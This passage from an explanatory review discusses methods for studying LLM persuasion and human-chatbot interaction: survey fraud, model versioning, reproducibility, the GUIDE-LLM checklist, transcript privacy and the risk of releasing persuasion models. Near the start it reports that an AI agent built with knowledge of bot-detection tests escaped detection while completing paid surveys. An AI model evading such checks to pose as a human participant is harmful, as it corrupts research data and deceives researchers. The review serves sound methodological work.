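| Commercial AI agents with simple instructions | 100% |

Participants from Prolific, which many of the persuasion studies used, did not differ significantly from the in-person group in how often they failed the tests for AI agents. The failures on other platforms may include people who pasted text or looked up answers, as well as AI agents. An agent built with full knowledge of the tests escaped detection, but it cost $6.23 to complete a survey that paid $1.

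People who get help from an LLM, or who cheat without one, may be a bigger problem than bots. Rilla and colleagues ran a pilot study on Prolific in which 45 percent of participants copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes research by Litman, who found that many apparent bots were people abroad with little English who were answering for money. An outside expert quoted in Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* also saw coordinated human fraud as part of a broader problem. In a persuasion study, participants who let ChatGPT write their side of the conversation may barely read the arguments, which would make the persuasive effect look smaller.

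Researchers can disable pasting, record typing patterns or hold supervised video sessions. They can also recruit from official records, as Velez and colleagues did by emailing registered voters single-use codes. But Rilla and colleagues warn that conspicuous checks may make participants suspect that AI is involved, which is a particular problem when studying how they treat a human partner.

### A treatment that is never the same twice

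An LLM writes something new for each participant, unlike a printed leaflet, which is the same for every reader. A randomised experiment can still measure the overall effect of a given model with given instructions, but it is harder to tell which feature caused the effect. If a model instructed to be warm also writes longer messages, participants may be persuaded by the length rather than the warmth.

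Velez and colleagues had this problem even though their instructions for and against basic income were mirror images. In an early test, the assistant raised the subject in 8 of 40 conversations when arguing for the policy and in 2 of 40 when arguing against it. After they revised the instructions, the rates were 30 and 23 percent. Arguments against the policy also often began by acknowledging its benefits, while arguments for it often left out the drawbacks. The stealth assistant moved opponents of the policy by 0.057 SD and supporters by 0.022 SD, but this does not show that opponents were easier to persuade, because they saw more arguments and more one-sided ones.

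A similar problem affects the experiment that limited the AI to a debater's speed and message length. Under these limits, the AI gave fewer facts but also seemed more human, by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale. If seeming human makes a persuader more convincing, the experiment understated how much writing less reduced the AI's persuasiveness.

Adjusting for length or the number of claims afterwards only partly helps, because participants influence both. Someone who keeps objecting may draw more arguments from the chatbot and also be harder to persuade, which would make extra arguments look less effective than they are. A stronger design fixes the other features in advance. Researchers can hold length constant, write several versions of each instruction, and check a sample of transcripts to see whether the groups differ only in the intended way.

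### One model, one date

A result from one model may not hold for another. In a survey experiment by Velez and colleagues, a conversation about basic income moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek V3.2 and 0.82 SD with Claude Sonnet 5. Treating the two estimates as independent, the uncertainty in the gap is:

standard error = √(0.097² + 0.106²) ≈ 0.14 SD

95% interval = 0.26 ± 0.28, or about −0.03 to 0.54 SD

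The gap could therefore be very large or absent. Testing several models gives a better idea of how general a result is. The three contests between AI and human persuaders over policy opinions used models from four companies, and the results did not differ meaningfully between experiments.

Old persuasion results probably understate what current models can do. Old studies of how people behave toward chatbots could be wrong in either direction, because both the models and the people using them change. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and many people have since become used to talking with LLMs. Testing an old and a new model at the same time, with the same pool of participants, would separate changes in the technology from changes in the public. This works only if the old model is still available and the original study identified its exact version.

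### Which problems to look for first

In studies comparing how people treat human and machine partners, the most important things to check are whether participants actually interacted with a partner and whether they believed what the researchers told them about it. Hypothetical scenarios can produce a difference that disappears in real interactions, while a real difference can go undetected if participants don't believe what they were told. The machine's age also matters, because most of the pooled evidence predates LLMs.

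The comparison group and different drop-out rates between groups matter most when judging whether a persuasion study found a real effect. The main reason the effect might not occur outside the study is that participants are paid to pay attention. If the researchers also claim to know why the chatbot was persuasive, the first thing to check is whether its messages differed in other ways too. In both persuasion studies and studies of how people behave toward chatbots, participants who take part online without supervision may use AI to write their answers, which can make the results misleading. This risk depends heavily on the platform.

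## What must be reported so that others can check and repeat a study?

Researchers need to report the exact version of the model, how they connected to it, its settings and the instructions it received. They also need to share their analysis code and as much of the data as participants' privacy allows. Even then, others may not be able to repeat the study if the company that owns the model has changed or withdrawn it.

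### Why a chatbot study is hard to repeat

A product name seldom identifies a model. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, points out that "ChatGPT" has referred to several models, including GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Each model also comes in several versions, which OpenAI marks by date, as in "gpt-4o-2024-11-20". In the British experiments with 19 models, two versions of GPT-4o differed markedly in persuasiveness, so readers of a paper that named only "GPT-4o" would not have known which effect to expect.

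The same version of a model can behave differently depending on how people reach it. Participants may use a company's website, or researchers may connect their own software to the model through an application programming interface (API). The two routes can differ in their system prompts, safety filters and whether the model remembers earlier conversations.

Companies also change models without notice. *A Primer for Evaluating Large Language Models in Social-Science Research* (Abdurahman, Salkhordeh Ziabari and colleagues, 2025) describes tests in which GPT-4 had to reason step by step about whether numbers were prime. Between March and June 2023, its accuracy fell from 84 to 51 percent and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to about four. A change like that could ruin a persuasion experiment, because chatbots persuade best when they supply many facts. Companies may also stop offering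 a model.

Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt, because it picks each piece of text partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness it uses. At a temperature of zero the replies should be identical, but small differences in how the hardware does the calculations can still alter them. Users can no longer set the temperature on some newer models, including GPT-5. Researchers can make replies repeatable on models they run themselves by setting a seed, a number that fixes the starting point of the random choices, but seeds do not work reliably on commercial models.

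### Reproducing an analysis and replicating a study

To reproduce an analysis, other researchers apply the same code to the same data and check whether they get the same numbers, which doesn't require running the chatbot again. To replicate a study, they run it again with new participants. A finding can replicate even when parts of the original analysis are hard to reproduce. In the 2024 experiments on conspiracy beliefs, some of the published values were hard to reproduce, but belief in conspiracy theories fell again when the same researchers ran new experiments with new participants.

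The table shows which of the two each obstacle blocks.

| Obstacle | Reproducing the analysis | Replicating the study |
|---|---|---|
| Missing data or analysis code | Blocked | Possible if the paper describes the procedure fully |
| Vague model name or missing instructions | Possible from saved data | Blocked, because nobody knows which treatment to give |
| Changed or retired model | Possible from saved data | Possible only with a different model |
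| Random variation in replies | Possible from saved data | Possible, because averages even it out |

Random variation in a model's replies is a smaller problem for persuasion studies than it may seem. Participants write different messages, so their conversations would differ even if the model always gave the same reply to the same message. With hundreds of conversations in each group, the model's variation mostly adds to the margin of error that researchers already report.

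When an LLM also helps with the analysis, researchers need to save every output it contributes. In the British experiments, an LLM with web search rated the accuracy of the chatbots' claims in April and May 2025. Anyone who repeated those ratings today would be searching a different web, possibly with a different model, so other researchers can reproduce the accuracy figures only from the original ratings.

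When a model is no longer available, a replication has to use a newer one. The basic finding about conspiracy beliefs held when GPT-5.2 replaced GPT-4.

### How often published studies report enough

The best figures on reproducibility come from software engineering, where researchers test LLMs on programming tasks. Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, cite a check of 85 papers from two leading conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and shared materials such as code. Only five of those 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the published results. Most attempts therefore failed because something was missing, before randomness or model updates could affect the results.

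Baltes and colleagues cite a second check, which covered 72 papers on security and software engineering. Every paper had at least one problem specific to LLMs, and the papers discussed only 15.7 percent of these problems.

These fields differ from the study of persuasion, where the participants are people and a paper usually involves far less code. Feuerriegel and colleagues report that authors in behavioural science frequently left out even the exact model version or the prompts. They base this on their experience of supervising students and reviewing manuscripts, not on a count.

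### The GUIDE-LLM checklist

To make such gaps rarer, Feuerriegel and colleagues developed GUIDE-LLM, a checklist for behavioural and social science. They published it in *Nature Human Behaviour* in July 2026 as *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*. The checklist's 14 items came from a Delphi study, in which experts judge proposals separately over several rounds and the organisers revise the proposals between rounds.

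Ten researchers first drafted 29 items. In the first round, 68 experts rated each item from −2 (strongly exclude) to +2 (strongly include). The organisers then dropped an item on environmental impact and merged several others, which left 22. In the second round, 80 experts voted to include or exclude each item, and an item needed more than two-thirds of the votes to be included.

| Group | Items | Votes to include |
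|---|---|---|
| Scope | Purpose of the LLM; degree of human supervision | 97.5%; 73.8% |
| Model | Exact version; means of access; settings; customisation; memory between sessions | 100%; 85.0%; 93.8%; 83.8%; 78.8% |
| Prompts | Exact prompts; system-wide instructions | 98.8%; 87.5% |
| Data and privacy | Handling of personal data | 75.0% |
| Validation | Human checks of the output; later processing of the output | 85.0%; 77.5% |
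| Reproducibility | Code for running the model | 85.0% |
| Competing interests | Funding, free access, jobs and other ties | 72.5% |

The eight items that failed are optional in the online version. Three of them matter a great deal for persuasion studies: conversation transcripts, comparison with other models and the reasons for choosing a model.

Transcripts missed inclusion in the checklist by one vote, with 53 of 80 votes (66.25 percent). Several experts told the organisers informally that they had voted against items they valued because they wanted a short list that applied to almost every study. That is reasonable for a general checklist, since someone who uses an LLM to sort newspaper articles has no conversations to share. In a persuasion study, however, the transcripts are the only full record of what participants read. Without them, nobody else can check whether the chatbot followed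 its instructions or whether two versions differed in ways the researchers didn't intend. Journals that publish persuasion studies would do well to require transcripts or a stated reason for withholding them.

There is a better case for leaving comparison across models optional, since it received only 48.8 percent of the votes and can be expensive. Suppose first ratings leave a spread of 15 points in opinions unexplained. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two models, researchers would need:

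people per model = 2 × (2.8 × 15 / 2)² ≈ 880

A study of one model can still be valuable if its conclusions are about that model and not about chatbots in general.

Explaining the choice of model takes only a sentence or two, and readers need it to interpret the result. A researcher estimating the influence of today's chatbots should test one that many people use, but a model that will still be available in ten years may be better for comparing persuasive strategies. The item on explaining the choice of model received 53.8 percent.

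Feuerriegel and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The experts who voted were also authors, and the offer of co-authorship may have influenced who took part. Experts could not abstain in the second round of voting, even on subjects they knew little about. The organisers drafted all the original items, and 68 of the 80 experts worked in North America or Europe. The checklist was written mainly for models that handle only text. Above all, it covers what researchers report, not how well they design a study, so a badly run experiment could satisfy every item.

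### Ties to AI companies

The item on competing interests passed with the lowest share of votes. It covers current and past funding, free computing or access to models, jobs, shares, and relatives who work for a company with a financial interest in LLMs. Researchers are supposed to list these whether or not they think they affected the study.

Such ties are common. Eighteen of the checklist's authors declared funding from, or work for, technology companies such as Google, OpenAI and Amazon. Two others list Microsoft Research as their affiliation but do not appear in the statement of competing interests. Readers who rely on that statement alone would miss these two ties, which is a good argument for the checklist's broad definition.

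Companies have a stake in research on persuasion, because a finding that their model easily changes people's minds could attract regulation, and a ranking of models could embarrass one company and help another. Researchers who get free access to a company's models may also depend on its goodwill to continue their work, even if it has no say in what they publish. Such ties do not by themselves make a result wrong.

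### Completing the checklist for one study

The GUIDE-LLM website links to completed checklists for studies on topics such as health aid and harmful online content, but to none for a persuasion study. The three British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues are a good test of the checklist because they used LLMs in many ways. The final version appeared in *Science* as *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (2025). The table gives answers to the checklist's 14 items, taken from the paper's main text, methods section and statements on data and funding.

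| Item | Reported | Missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Persuading people, writing issue statements, choosing replies, finding and rating claims | – |
| Human supervision | Researchers reviewed the issue statements by hand | Whether anyone monitored the live chats |
| Exact version | Dates for two versions of GPT-4o, sizes of the open models | Dates for GPT-4.5 and GPT-3.5 |
| Means of access | OpenAI's API for training the scoring model | How the chats reached the other commercial models |
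| Settings | Number of candidate replies, search setting of the fact-checking model | Temperature, length limit and seed |
| Customisation | Both kinds of persuasion training | – |
| Memory | – | Whether anything carried over between a person's chats |
| Exact prompts | Outline of all eight strategies, with full text in the supplement | – |
| System-wide instructions | Persuasive instructions in the supplement | Whether the models had any other standing instructions |
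| Personal data | Informed consent and approval by three review bodies | Whether people agreed to AI companies processing their answers |
| Human checks | Two professional fact-checkers assessed 198 messages | Checks on any model other than GPT-4o |
| Later processing | Cut-off for accuracy, exclusion of chats without claims | Treatment of refusals and failed replies |
| Code | Analysis code and aggregated data are public | Whether the public code can also run the chats |
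| Competing interests | None declared; public and charitable funding | Any earlier funding from AI companies |

This reporting is thorough by the standards of the software engineering papers. A detail counts as missing here if it is not where a reader would look first. The supplement has 170 tables and may contain some of these details. A completed checklist would spare readers the search, because researchers can answer an item by giving the page number where the detail appears.

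An unreported temperature would probably make little difference to the average effect. The limited human check is a more serious gap. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so the good agreement between the fact-checkers and the LLM may not hold for the other models, some of which made more claims and were less accurate.

On the optional items, the researchers compared many models and explained why they chose them, but withheld the raw conversations to protect participants' privacy. Others can therefore recalculate the persuasive effects but cannot recount the claims in the conversations. The explanation that LLMs persuade through the number of claims they make depends on that count.

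Others could replicate only part of the study. Anyone with enough computing power can download and rerun the same Llama and Qwen models. But the researchers used OpenAI's service to train the scoring model, which chose the most persuasive replies, from GPT-4o. If OpenAI withdrew the scoring model, even the original team could not repeat that part of the experiment.

The website advises researchers to complete the checklist during a study, not after it. Several of the gaps in the table are details, such as a version date or a setting, that take seconds to record at the time but may be impossible to recover once a company has updated its service.

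### Which prompts to publish

For *Reporting and Reviewing LLM-Integrated Systems in HCI*, Felix Navarro, Syriani and Arawjo (2026) interviewed 18 researchers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the study of how people use technology. Most opposed requiring authors to publish every prompt. They preferred to publish a prompt if a paper's claims depended on it, it had been hard to write, or others could reuse it. A system may contain dozens or hundreds of prompts, and readers learn little from the exact wording behind a simple "summarise" button.

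Baltes and colleagues recommend fuller disclosure, with exceptions for privacy and confidentiality. One reason is that authors cannot always tell which details matter. In research that Baltes and colleagues cite, changing only a prompt's formatting shifted a model's accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. One of the HCI researchers recalled that a small change to a prompt disrupted a workshop, and the paper about the system never mentioned it.

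The two positions largely agree on persuasion studies. The instructions to the chatbot are the treatment, so the claims always depend on them, and the rest can go in a supplement. How researchers arrived at the final wording gets less attention. *GUIDE-LLM* includes a request to describe how prompts changed during a study and whether early results led to the changes. Suppose a team tries 20 sets of instructions in small pilots and uses the most successful one in the main experiment. If the main experiment has new participants, its estimate is still sound, but it applies to the best of 20 attempts, not to what a typical user's instructions would achieve.

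The HCI researchers also distinguished two standards of repetition. The "hard" standard requires that others can recreate the exact model, settings and prompts. The "soft" standard requires only that they can get a similar result with another model and a similar amount of work. The soft standard is enough for a claim that chatbots can weaken conspiracy beliefs, though the claim is stronger if it holds for several models. A claim that one company's model persuades better than another's must meet the hard standard.

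### Open-weight or commercial models

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. If a developer publishes them, the model is "open-weight", and anyone can download a copy and keep it. Abdurahman and colleagues recommend using open-weight models wherever possible and compare sharing the weights to sharing the manual that human raters followed. They want researchers who choose a commercial model to justify the choice. Baltes and colleagues recommend adding an open model for comparison.

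Most of the HCI researchers nevertheless preferred commercial models. They found these models easier to work with and more capable, and some had free credits. Speed was especially important, because a slow reply changes how people experience a conversation. Several researchers had tried open models and given up. Others chose open models to keep users' data private.

The strongest argument for using commercial models in persuasion research is that people use them. A study of a chatbot that nobody talks to would reveal little about how chatbots influence people in daily life, even if the study were perfectly repeatable. But a commercial model may no longer be available when researchers want to compare it with a newer one.

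Including the same archived open model in every study would give researchers a fixed point of comparison. Suppose that model moves opinion by 8 points in 2026 and 6 points in 2030, while the leading commercial model of the day moves it by 12 points both times. Readers could infer that people had become harder to persuade and that commercial models had improved enough to make up for it. If they had only the commercial results, they would see no change. The comparison works only if researchers also keep the same issues, instructions and type of participant, save the software they used to run the model, and record its numerical precision.

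### Transcripts and privacy

People reveal a lot in conversations with a chatbot, so removing their names may not make them anonymous. Someone who mentions a rare illness, a small town and a former employer can be easy to identify. Publishing only the chatbot's side would not fully protect users, because chatbots tend to repeat what users tell them.

Researchers who don't publish all their conversations can still release a checked sample with personal details removed, which the optional item in GUIDE-LLM allows. They can also let other researchers apply to read the full conversations if they agree not to identify anyone. A third option is to publish measurements for each conversation, such as its length and number of claims, although others can then check only what the original team thought to measure. All of these are easier if the original consent form asks about sharing.

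The company that runs a commercial model receives what participants say to it, even if researchers withhold the transcripts from other scientists. In the British experiments, some of the material used to train the scoring model through OpenAI's service included participants' age, party and political views. According to GUIDE-LLM, some providers may store or inspect what they receive even if they do not train on it. The checklist therefore covers whether participants agreed to this and whether the provider offered to delete the data.

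### Materials that could help manipulators

Hackenburg and colleagues warn that people could use methods like their reward modelling to promote extreme views or stir up unrest. Full openness would let other scientists check the results, but it would also help anyone who wanted to copy the system.

The risk depends on what researchers release. Publishing the instructions adds little risk, because the most effective strategy was to provide facts and evidence, which anyone could think of. Analysis code adds even less. The main risk comes from releasing a trained scoring model, or the tens of thousands of conversations, each linked to a person's later opinion, that someone could use to train one. Collecting those conversations took a large budget and many thousands of participants.

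Researchers could publish the instructions and the analysis, and give the training data and any trained model only to people who apply and explain why they need them. Fewer outsiders will then check the work, and whoever controls access could favour friendly colleagues over critics. Having an independent archive decide on applications would reduce the risk of favouritism.
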